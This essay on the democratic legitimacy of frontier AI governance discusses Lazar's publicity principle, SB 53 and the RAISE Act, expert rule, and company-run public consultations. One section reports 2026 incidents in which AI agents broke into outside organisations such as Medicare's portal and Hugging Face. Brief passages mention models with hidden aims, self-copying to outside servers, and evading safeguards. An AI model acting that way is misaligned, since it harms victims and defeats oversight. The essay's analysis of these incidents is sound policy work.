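The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), applies the publicity principle to AI. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and beliefs when they can't do the same to you, and governing as settling, applying and enforcing the rules of an institution. A welfare agency that uses software to decide claims and a platform that decides which posts to remove are both governing in this sense.

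Lazar thinks that such power has to be used for good ends, in the right way and by the right people. Good results satisfy only the first condition, so people would still have reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator. Power is used in the right way when decision-makers keep to known limits, treat like cases alike and answer to someone who can challenge or replace them. The right people are those the governed have authorised through democratic processes.

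The duty to explain follows from the last two conditions. People can't challenge a breach they can't detect, and authorising someone to act in secret is like signing a blank consent form. So any reasonably competent citizen must be able to work out whether those in power have a right to that power and use it properly, which is possible only if those in power can explain their decisions. They owe this explanation mainly to the whole political community, because everyone has a stake in who governs, including people a particular decision doesn't affect.

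Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer appoint 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. When one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish, you have no way to tell him from any other stranger giving orders. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority. One could answer that the constable has authority but you don't know it, just as someone may own a house under a will that nobody has found. If so, transparency is evidence of legitimacy rather than part of it. That would make little practical difference to you, since you would still have no good reason to obey.

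Citizens need to know which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, who chose them and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result. The explanation does not have to describe the inside of a neural network. In Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A class action revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes, a method it should not have used, and people could understand this error without a degree in computer science.

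Some critics say that results matter more than reasons, since a patient would rather take a drug that works than one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that medicine is special because doctors can test drugs in trials, and patients have good reason to trust their doctors, who also want them to recover. A frontier developer, by contrast, earns money from releasing a model whether or not it benefits the public.

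Lazar treats openness as necessary but not sufficient for legitimacy, so a developer that published every internal email would still need democratic authorisation. Users don't give that authorisation by accepting a company's terms of service, because they often have no reasonable alternative and can't consent on behalf of other people the product affects.

It is also unclear how much of a developer's work counts as governing. A developer applies a rule to the user when its model refuses a request. But if it releases a model that could help a hacker attack a hospital, it puts patients at risk without making a rule for them to follow. The patients have at least as good a complaint as the user, but their complaint rests more on the argument about risk than on Lazar's definition.

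### How openness helps, and when it fails

Outsiders can catch errors that insiders miss. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw in a safety test, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent reviewers will notice it. This works only if the reviewers receive enough detail and look in different places. If all 20 rerun the company's own test and the flaw is in its design, they may do no better than one reviewer. Someone must also be able to act on their findings before the company releases the system.

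Rivals who can see what a developer is doing don't have to assume the worst. In 1909 British ministers were arguing over whether to build four or six new battleships. The government feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its own programme, and settled on eight. The German fleet then grew much more slowly than the Admiralty had predicted. With the payoffs in the stag hunt example, raising a developer's confidence in its rivals from 30% to 50% would make it wait. But information reassures rivals only if it is favourable and they can verify it. An accurate report that a competitor is two months from a breakthrough would speed up the race, and a detailed report might help others catch up.

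Voters and courts can punish only the conduct they know about. A court also needs a law that someone has broken and a claimant or prosecutor with the right to bring a case. No judge could enforce the voluntary White House Accord, however widely newspapers reported a breach. Voters may have to wait two years for an election, and by then they may care more about something else.

Openness can also weaken rumours. If people suspect that a model has copied itself onto outside servers, a denial from the company will reassure few of them, but records examined by an independent investigator might reassure more. The records won't help if people distrust the investigator as much as the company, or if the rumour is true. If it is true, trust should fall, so that people accept the company's power only as far as it deserves. Experiments have tested whether openness raises trust in practice.

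### What developers must disclose

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, it requires developers to publish a framework that states which capabilities they would treat as a catastrophic risk and how they would reduce that risk. They must review the framework every year, publish any changes within 30 days, and publish a report on each new frontier model. The law also forbids them to lie about catastrophic risks or about whether they are following their framework, so a company's published promises can now be used as evidence against it.

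The public learns much less about what goes wrong. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The office sends the legislature and governor an annual report that combines the incidents and removes identifying details. The law, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, exempts the original reports from public records requests.

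New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators, and signed those amendments, which bring it close to California's law, in March 2026. Legislators did win a faster deadline for reporting incidents. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that developers will have 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. In California the reporting period starts only once they have established that it occurred, and establishing this could take weeks.

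The amended Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules. According to PolicyRisk, private citizens can't sue under the Act, so anyone harmed by a late report depends on the state to enforce it.

Lazar accepts that representatives may sometimes receive an explanation on the public's behalf, as when a military briefs legislators in a secure room. California's system could meet that standard if legislators saw the incident reports themselves. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), officials may share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government. But the law doesn't require them to, and a legislator who sees only anonymised totals can't check whether a particular company broke its own rules.

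### Seeing inside before release

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before outsiders know it exists. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, warned in 2025 that almost nobody was governing this internal use. It was most worried about companies using a model with hidden aims to help build its successors, and about a small group gaining enormous power before anyone noticed. Its proposals included internal rules on who may use such a model and for what, a board to oversee that use, and disclosure of key facts to selected outsiders such as government agencies. SB 53 partly meets these proposals by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services, every three months, a confidential summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use.

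Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares by refusing. Later that year he and Dean Ball, a policy analyst who is usually more sceptical of AI regulation, published a joint proposal in *Time*. They wanted companies to disclose major new capabilities as soon as they observed them, the goals and rules they were training models to follow, and their reasons for believing a model was safe. They also called for legal protection for whistleblowers. Early notice of a new capability would give legislators time to act before a release, but it would also show rivals that the capability was achievable.

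Whistleblowers matter because each of these arrangements otherwise relies on a company to report its own failures. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Its main protection covers employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which leaves out contractors and many engineers who might notice a problem first. From 2027, the state is also due to publish yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

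In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators. These evaluators could compare what a company reports with its internal records and see a model before the public does, without waiting for an employee to come forward. Their usefulness depends largely on whether they may publish their findings or take them to a regulator without the company's permission, and whether the company can end their access if it dislikes what they find.

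Banking shows the danger of relying on confidential oversight. American bank supervisors have long had standing access to the banks they oversee. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it. Supervisors keep such findings confidential, so the bank's depositors did not know about them. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but did not make the bank fix them in time.

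OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also setting up a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Austin (2026) notes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the companies modelled it on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and Austin objects that the new authority will answer to no comparable body.

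| What developers or officials disclose | Source of the duty | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53 | Everyone | Yearly review; changes within 30 days |
| Report on a new frontier model | SB 53 | Everyone | Before or at release |
| Critical safety incident | SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| Critical safety incident | RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after reasonable belief |
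| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Both laws | An appropriate authority | 24 hours |
| Summary of risks from internal use | SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months |
| Anonymised summary of incidents | Both laws | State leaders | Yearly, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York |
| Internal work on models | Companies' pledges | Embedded evaluators | Continuously, once admitted |
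| Major new capability | Kokotajlo and Ball's proposal | Everyone | When the company first observes it |

### How long disclosure took in 2026

In 2026 AI agents entered the computer systems of several outside organisations, and how long it took for anyone to find out varied widely. An agent entered the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June, and the Australian government learned of it 84 days later, on 10 September. An organisation that finds out within three days can change its passwords and check what the intruder touched, but after 84 days it may no longer have the records it needs for that check.

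The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, came to light much faster because the victim noticed. OpenAI's agents carried it out on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. By its own account, OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator, published detailed reports 37 days later, on 26 August. Anthropic took longer to disclose some of its incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that the company announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April. The earliest test had therefore taken place at least 91 days before the announcement.

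These delays combine the time a developer takes to notice an intrusion with the time it then takes to tell anyone. A legal deadline shortens only the second. If a developer had discovered the Medicare intrusion on the day it happened, a 15-day limit would have run out on 3 July and a 72-hour limit on 21 June. But if it had discovered the intrusion on 26 August, the 15-day limit would have let it wait until 10 September. A company that monitors its agents poorly can therefore take longer to disclose an intrusion without missing the deadline.

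Current law might not cover such an intrusion. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a loss of control counts as a critical incident under SB 53 if it causes death or bodily injury. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives a broader reading of the law, which includes major property damage and a model's deliberate evasion of its developer's safeguards. An agent that entered a government portal and hurt nobody might not meet either definition. Even if the intrusion counted, SB 53 would require the developer to report it to an office in California but not to the government in Canberra. Changing the definition of an incident and adding a duty to warn the victim would probably help more than cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to three.

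### Behind closed doors in the Senate

The same dispute arises over how legislators learn about AI. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums" in which technology executives and others briefed senators in private. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) argues that this was a serious mistake. Neither the press nor the public could check the executives' claims, and the Senate released no comprehensive record. The resulting report called for new spending on AI but contained little about limits on it, and mentioned data centres once. Hickok and Rotenberg had asked Schumer at the time to open the meetings, and Rotenberg points out that even the 9/11 Commission, which dealt with national security, held public hearings. They want the Democrats who will control the Senate from January 2027 to begin with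 open hearings that include workers, parents and people whom AI systems have harmed.

They also blame the closed forums in part for the failure of several AI bills, arguing that without public hearings people had little understanding of why the bills were needed. This claim is harder to establish, because Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations, and Congress had held some public hearings on AI, including one in May 2023 at which Sam Altman of OpenAI testified.

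People often speak more frankly in private, though. James Madison said that secrecy let delegates to the 1787 Constitutional Convention change their minds, because they would have felt bound to defend positions they had taken in public. The economist Ellen Meade and the political scientist David Stasavage found a similar effect at the Federal Reserve, which agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of its interest-rate meetings. Members voiced less disagreement afterwards, even though the transcripts are published with a five-year delay. The political theorist Simone Chambers argues that speakers with an audience tend towards shallow arguments that please the crowd.

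The best-known argument on the other side comes from the political theorist Jon Elster, who held that an audience forces speakers to hide their self-interest and argue for the common good, and that some come to believe what they say. The evidence is mixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study by Daniel Naurin in which industry lobbyists in the European Union appealed to self-interest more in public than in private. Elster wanted constitution-makers to use private committees for serious discussion and public sessions to ensure that any deal could withstand scrutiny.

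Madison's argument for secrecy applies to people who are trying to reach a decision together. It applies much less to a chief executive telling senators what his product can do, since he is giving evidence and has a large financial interest in what they believe. Senators could hear that evidence in public and still bargain over a bill in private. Courts already work this way, with public testimony and private jury deliberations.

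## The case for representatives and experts

Schumer's forums were private, but the senators who attended had to face voters. On one view of legitimacy, AI policy needs little more than this accountability to voters. Citizens elect legislators, who pass laws and set up agencies. The agencies hire experts, keep some of what they learn secret, and answer to the legislature and the courts. Citizens who dislike the results can vote for different legislators.

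Supporters of governance by representatives and experts think wider participation would take a lot of money and effort and add little legitimacy. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a paper on whose values AI systems should follow, recommends indirect democratic oversight because direct participation could be expensive and slow, and could place a heavy burden on citizens. It acknowledges that AI could make it easier for people to deliberate together, which would weaken the objection.

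*Democratising AI* (Seger and colleagues, 2023) separates four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider involvement in building it, a wider share of the profits and a wider say in governing it. The paper gives governance the main role because it settles the trade-offs among the others. For instance, a public with a say in governance might decide against giving everyone a model that can design poisons. Annette Zimmermann, a philosopher who defends democratic control of AI, likewise points out in *How to Fight the Broligarchy by Democratizing AI* (2026) that widespread access to AI does not give ordinary people control over how companies build it, which is the control in dispute here.

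### Himmelreich's five objections

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics in general. They identify eight "traps", which are plausible but mistaken arguments against democratising AI. They accept that democratisation may have real drawbacks but object to dismissing it too early. Other philosophers have answered Himmelreich more directly.

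Himmelreich's most basic objection is that AI creates no new need for legitimacy. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) sets out his reasoning. Participation needs a justification because it takes money and time and can lead to worse-informed decisions. Coercion, pervasive effects on people's lives, or their involvement in a shared scheme of cooperation would justify it, but Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these. Judges could send people to prison long before software advised them on sentencing, and he attributes AI's pervasive effects to the underlying social structures.

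Maas and Moreno Inglés answer that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work. They call this coercion in a broader sense. That stretches the word a long way, since nobody can easily opt out of the electricity grid either, and most people are content for a regulator to oversee it. For frontier AI, there is a simpler answer. A model that could help someone release a pathogen endangers people who have never used it, and that danger is new. Himmelreich's article appeared ten months before ChatGPT, when the debate was mostly about software that scores defendants or job applicants. His objection fails for frontier models, but the reply shows only that someone answerable to the public must decide, and that could be a legislature.

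Himmelreich also thinks participation is redundant, because democracies already have institutions that can govern AI. Wielinga and Buijsman reply in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (2024) that a law such as the EU's AI Act leaves many important choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, does not decide whether companies may replace their translators with AI. But the law also leaves a bakery free to replace its staff with a machine, and few people conclude that the town should vote on it. Wielinga and Buijsman would say the difference is domination, meaning power over people's lives that those people cannot check.

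Whether participation is redundant depends on the country. A European assembly might duplicate some of the Commission's work, but the United States has no federal licensing office for an assembly to duplicate. Himmelreich could still argue that the obvious remedy there is to pass the missing law.

His objection about resources is stronger. Participation takes time, money and connections, which the most marginalised people have least of, so those who take part may be those who need it least. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants. They would also focus participation on governing AI rather than designing it, because design demands more work from participants and may mainly serve the company. They admit that some people, such as benefit claimants who are too ill to work, could not take part even if paid, so somebody else would have to represent them.

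Himmelreich's objection defeats the idea that the public should help decide about every AI system, but it is a weak argument against an occasional assembly on the most dangerous ones. Paying 150 members $250 a day for ten days costs $375,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a frontier model. Doing the same for 1,000 systems a year would cost $375 million and need 150,000 people, each giving up two working weeks.

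Himmelreich also objects that participation is "morally myopic", because it leads the public to overlook some problems and creates moral problems of its own. Residents reviewing a city's chatbot, for example, would probably notice rude answers before they thought about the workers abroad who had labelled its training data. A majority may also understand a minority's interests and still override them. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim, where the Muslims would probably never get a mosque because residents vote on everything anyone wants to build.

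Masley sees the same danger in the argument over data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. About a quarter of Americans say they use chatbots daily, and he thinks campaigners who say nobody is asking for data centres are excluding those people from the debate. He also warns progressives that a model whose values the public had voted on would be more conservative than they expect. He still thinks people may rightly demand a say over new weapons or over AI companies' growing wealth and power. His argument supports a limit on what any majority should decide, whether in a legislature or a citizens' assembly. In both cases the usual protection is rights that courts enforce.

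Finally, Himmelreich argues that participation is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to call for it. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, letting everyone vote on the program may not help them. Lin, in *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, replies that Himmelreich relies mainly on two thin ideas of democracy, as competitive elections and as a fair way of adding up preferences. In a deliberative body, people can hear evidence and change their minds before they decide. Wielinga and Buijsman think a process that gives oppressed groups an effective voice would probably reduce such injustices, though they concede there may be better remedies.

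A woman wrongly rejected by a hiring program surely needs a lawyer and an anti-discrimination law more than a citizens' assembly. But this objection to public participation has little bearing on the case for a public say over frontier AI, which starts from the risks that companies impose on everyone.

Himmelreich's position is closer to that of Maas and Moreno Inglés than his title suggests. He wants to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which might mean an AI agency that publishes draft rules, answers objections and explains itself to elected committees. Maas and Moreno Inglés want representative groups, rather than everybody, to take part. The two sides still disagree about power, because Maas and Moreno Inglés think real control would include the ability to refuse a system before anyone builds it, and an agency that only has to answer objections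 can go ahead despite them.

### Rule by those who know best

Some arguments for experts go further than Himmelreich's. Plato argued that governing takes skill, and compared a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. If a mistake with advanced AI could kill everyone, people have a much stronger interest in a good decision than in having a tiny share in making it. Experts who governed well would also consider the interests of children, foreigners and future generations, none of whom can vote.

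Suppose a decision has a right answer and each of five experts has an independent 80% chance of finding it. A majority of them will be right about 94% of the time. If 1,001 voters each have an independent 48% chance, the majority will be right about 10% of the time. At 52% each, it will be right about 90% of the time. Large votes magnify small biases, so a defender of guardianship needs to show only that the public is slightly worse than chance on such questions. However, the calculation assumes independent judgments, and both experts and voters often make the same mistake for the same reason.

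Robert Dahl answered the argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), choosing the subject on which it looked strongest. He thought Americans had in effect handed their nuclear decisions to a small group of guardians. To deserve that power, the guardians would need moral competence as well as technical skill, meaning that they understood the right ends and were inclined to pursue them. Knowing physics helps someone calculate how many people a warhead would kill, but not judge how many foreign civilians a government may kill to protect its own. Dahl saw no reason to think that nuclear strategists were better at such judgments than other people.

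He also thought that guardians needed watching, because knowledge does not stop people from using power for their own ends. A patient who follows a doctor's advice has delegated a decision and can still change doctors, but a people that hands power to guardians has given up control and may not get it back. By this test, the public has delegated power to a regulator if elected politicians can replace its leaders and rewrite its powers. The public has not delegated any power to the chief executive of a frontier developer, because only the board or the shareholders can dismiss them.

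A defender of guardianship might reply that if nobody has special moral competence, voters have none either. Dahl defended political equality on the grounds that adults are usually the best judges of their own interests, so anyone who claims authority over them without their consent has to prove an unusual superiority. His argument does not show that voters will choose well. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) examine a current version of the dispute, in which experts on ethics would decide what values AI should follow. They conclude that experts and democratic procedures may each be insufficient alone.

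Somebody also has to choose the experts. Masley quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, about a board of nine outsiders that Google set up to advise on sensitive technologies. Campaigners objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, and the board collapsed within about a week. The dispute was about her moral views, so a test of technical skill could not have settled it.

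### Dangerous information and a government project

Another argument for letting representatives and experts decide is that they can examine information that would be dangerous to make public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted such information hazards into types in *Information Hazards* (2011). A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to information that is already public helps an attacker find what matters.

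These hazards limit public debate to different degrees. An assembly could discuss whether a company should release a model that can explain how to make a virus more lethal without seeing the virus's genetic sequence. But if the danger lay in a new idea for an attack, explaining it to the members would spread it. Even publishing a list of the attacks officials fear most could direct a terrorist's attention to them. Bostrom described these risks without concluding that governments should suppress more information. The hazards are a good reason to let a few people see some evidence on everyone else's behalf, as secret courts and legislative committees do in other fields, but they don't determine how much risk the public should bear.

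Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the security argument much further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to automate AI research by about 2027, with superintelligence soon after. He wrote that the leading companies guarded their secrets so poorly that China could steal them, and that no start-up could defend itself against a determined foreign intelligence service. He predicted that the US government would start its own project by 2027 or 2028 and move the core researchers into secure facilities. Companies could work on it as contractors, as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do for the Pentagon. He argued that if the project kept America's secrets safe, the country would have a big enough lead to use some of it to work on safety.

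Aschenbrenner also made an argument about legitimacy. He thought superintelligence would give whoever controlled it enormous military power, and he did not want a private chief executive to hold that power. A government has a chain of command, and in the United States the courts, Congress and the Constitution have restrained the armed forces for more than two centuries. That is a fair point against leaving superintelligence to companies. But courts and legislators can restrain only what they know about, and a secret project would hide its work from most of them. Announcing the project could also convince China that the United States was racing, which would reduce the mutual trust that a slowdown needs.

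### Amodei on elected governments

Dario Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's worry about private power but does not want a single government to take over. In September 2026 Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked him whether he would give up the technology to the government. He replied that one government could abuse it as easily as one company could, according to the exchange quoted in the newsletter Obsolete. He was more open to "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, but said it would take years to set up. Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. In November, after that report, Amodei denied holding this view and said AI must answer to "legitimate democratic processes".

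Amodei is more doubtful about legislatures as they work now. In a February podcast with Dwarkesh Patel, he suggested that representative governments might one day contribute to the constitution that Anthropic trains its models to follow, but added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow." He gave the same reason for caution about AI regulation.

*Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (Bolt, 2026), published on 30 November, has a headline in which Amodei admits that "no one" elected him. The words almost certainly come from an interview with Anderson Cooper that CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast a year earlier, in November 2025. Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. Amodei answered that no one had, and said this was one reason he favoured regulation. The remark is therefore poor evidence that he thinks voters should have no say on AI, and it is not evidence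 of how his views changed during 2026.

Obsolete finds a contradiction in the timing. Amodei has written that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2027, but joint governance would take years, so companies would have made the most important decisions before any elected body was ready. Obsolete also objects that a democratic process would begin by asking whether anyone should build such a technology. Amodei could reply that less careful companies would carry on if he stopped, which may justify continuing but does not give him the public's permission.

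Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act after the Commission proposed it, but California passed SB 53 within nine months of its introduction. In March 2020 Congress passed a pandemic relief law worth about $2 trillion in less than two weeks. Legislators move quickly when they agree, and much of the delay over AI comes from disagreement among them, which a company settles in its own favour if it acts in the meantime.

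### Do elections carry opinion about AI?

Ordinary representation confers input legitimacy only if voters' views reach the people who decide. Democrats won control of the Senate in the midterm elections of November 2026, but the result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Neither party had a clear lead on the issue in the AP-NORC poll six weeks earlier. A vote for a senator also covers taxes, immigration, abortion and much else, so the winner cannot tell from the result what voters wanted on AI. Exit polls help only a little, because someone who names the economy as the main issue may be thinking of grocery prices or of losing a job to AI.

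Public opinion on AI can have little effect on an election even when a large majority agrees. Suppose 5% of voters choose a candidate mainly for their position on AI, and 64% of those voters want slower development. A candidate who promises a slowdown gains 3.2 points from them and an opponent gains 1.8, a net advantage of 1.4 points. That could decide a close election, but a senator with a ten-point lead could ignore it.

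Money may matter more. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards. Masley describes some local political fights as proxy battles between the two AI companies' visions. Voters still decide these races, but companies they might want to restrain pay for many of the arguments they hear.

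Lin names two further weaknesses of relying on elected legislators. They often lack the expertise to keep up with new technology, and research on American policy has found that it follows the wishes of industry and the richest citizens more than those of the middle and working classes. Congress could fix the first weakness by hiring more technical staff, and its Office of Technology Assessment served that purpose until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Better advice would not fix the second, because a well-informed legislator can still favour donors.

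Local decisions about data centres provide a clearer test, because residents know what is proposed and who will vote on it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a large data centre called Project Blue inside the city. Residents had packed public meetings to complain about its use of water and power, and the council did what they asked. The developer then pursued the site outside the city limits, with a design that did not depend on the city's water.

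Elections have sometimes come too late to prevent a decision. In Prince William County, Virginia, the chair of the county board supported a huge complex of data centres and lost her party's primary in June 2023 to an opponent of the project. The outgoing board approved the complex that December, weeks before her successor took office. A judge voided the approval in August 2025 because the county had not given the public proper notice. In Georgia, where voters elect the commission that regulates electricity companies, they replaced two of its members by wide margins in November 2025, after a campaign about rising bills and data centres' power use. The old commission approved a very large expansion of generating capacity, mostly for data centres, before the new members took office.

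Voters in both places made their message clear enough, but the officials they had rejected could still make a decision that would last for decades. Frontier AI has the same problem on a larger scale, because no vote can withdraw a model once people around the world have copies of it.

Votes about data centres are also a poor guide to what people want from AI itself. Residents may object to noise, water use or higher bills and still use a chatbot every day. Masley, who thinks data centres do no more harm to their neighbours than other industries, suspects that much of the opposition expresses dislike of AI and the people who use it. Even if he is right, a town can decide only whether to allow the data centre. If it refuses, the company can build in another county and train the same model.

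## The case against company-run consultation

Since 2022, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have asked groups of between 1,000 and 80,000 people what their products should do. Some critics think these exercises do more harm than good, because a company that runs its own consultation can claim to have listened while keeping all the power it had before.

### Participation as cover

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns of "participation-washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing". The paper describes the same problem in other fields. International development agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes. Some cities required public workshops for planning approval, but planners could hold the workshops and ignore what residents told them.

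People also help build AI without being asked. Someone who picks out photos to pass a reCAPTCHA test, or drives with Google Maps open, supplies data that improves a company's models. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent to this work, let people refuse, and offer to pay those who agree. They prefer long partnerships with communities to short consultations, but doubt that such partnerships suit a business that profits by selling one product everywhere at little extra cost.

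A company that runs a consultation also chooses the question. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) cites interviews with AI developers suggesting that companies mostly want quick reactions to narrow questions and seldom ask the public to help decide what to build. The company then judges which recommendations are feasible, so it can ignore the answers it dislikes. A consensus among participants can also hide a minority's problem. For example, everyone has an interest in using their own language, but most people won't notice a threat to a language few of them speak.

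Garrison Lovely makes this complaint most bluntly in his newsletter Obsolete. He calls Anthropic's consultation little more than dressed-up market research, because the company asked people how they would adjust the machine but never whether anyone should build it. He doubts that any public would vote for a technology meant to replace its labour, or vote to let AI systems improve themselves. Polls don't settle whether he is right. In a September 2026 CBS News poll, very few Americans said they wanted to stop AI completely, but a question about replacing most workers might well get a different answer.

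Even some people who organise citizens' assemblies share the worry. In a speech summarised in DemNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, Claudia Chwalisz asked whether a process can ever provide genuine oversight of the organisation that commissioned it. She still regards the companies' experiments as useful building blocks.

A company does no harm by asking people what they think unless the consultation takes the place of something stronger. Companies sometimes overstate the significance of these exercises. OpenAI presents collective alignment, its programme of public input, as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used", but the programme's main exercise dealt with how a chatbot should answer questions, which is a much smaller matter. If these exercises are meant to make companies look accountable, they haven't convinced the public. In a March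 2026 poll, only 5% of Americans thought that organisations representing their interests were leading the development of AI. The exercises are more likely to sway legislators, who may see less need for a law if a company seems to have consulted people already.

### Challenging a company from outside

Cohen and Suzor recommend contestation instead, which means challenging a decision through channels that the decision-maker does not control. Voters contest a government when they back the opposition. The philosopher Philip Pettit added that citizens should be able to contest particular decisions through courts and ombudsmen. The prospect of a challenge also gives people in power a reason to listen before they decide. Cohen and Suzor want contestation to work alongside deliberation, and they say it needs people who can organise, a separation of powers, and information that doesn't come from the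 company.

Organising can stop a technology from being introduced, as tenants in Brooklyn showed. In 2018 the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers planned to replace the residents' keys with facial recognition. The tenants' association objected to the state housing regulator and campaigned against the plan, and the landlord dropped it in 2019. The tenants had not been invited to comment on the software's settings, and they contested whether the building should have it at all, a question Lovely says companies leave out.

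Unions can win terms that a company can't later ignore. Hollywood screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023, and the resulting contract lets them refuse to use AI and requires studios to tell them when material they receive is AI-generated. Lawsuits can also impose large costs. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement compensated authors for piracy without giving them control over training.

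Separating powers inside a company is harder. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. He was back within five days, after almost all the staff threatened to leave. In practice, employees and investors had more power than the board.

Cohen and Suzor also defend protest that follows no official procedure. In 2023 activists in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. State regulators still approved round-the-clock paid service that August. In October a taxi belonging to the company Cruise dragged a pedestrian along the street, and California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits. The protesters drew attention to the cars, but removing them from the road took an agency with the power to suspend permits.

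That official acted only after someone was hurt. Contestation works best on decisions that can be reversed, and a lawsuit would be little use after a model had helped to start a pandemic. For such a risk, critics of consultation need a law requiring companies to get permission first. Contestation also favours people who already have an organisation or a legal claim. The screenwriters bargained for their own profession, and the authors could sue because they owned copyrights. A lottery would at least reach people who have neither a union nor a legal claim.

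### A thousand Americans write rules for a chatbot

The best-documented company exercise is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 to let the public help write a model's constitution. Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for the public to guide technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI because a trial run without that filter had produced poor data. Those people therefore had no part in writing the rules, even though their employers or landlords might already have been using AI.

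Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the request made to participants: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them from Anthropic's existing constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 each.

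The organisers then cut the list to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and wishes that a constitution could not carry out. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a sensible technical judgment, but it also limited the agenda, since a wish that would have required Anthropic to change something other than the constitution could not become a rule.

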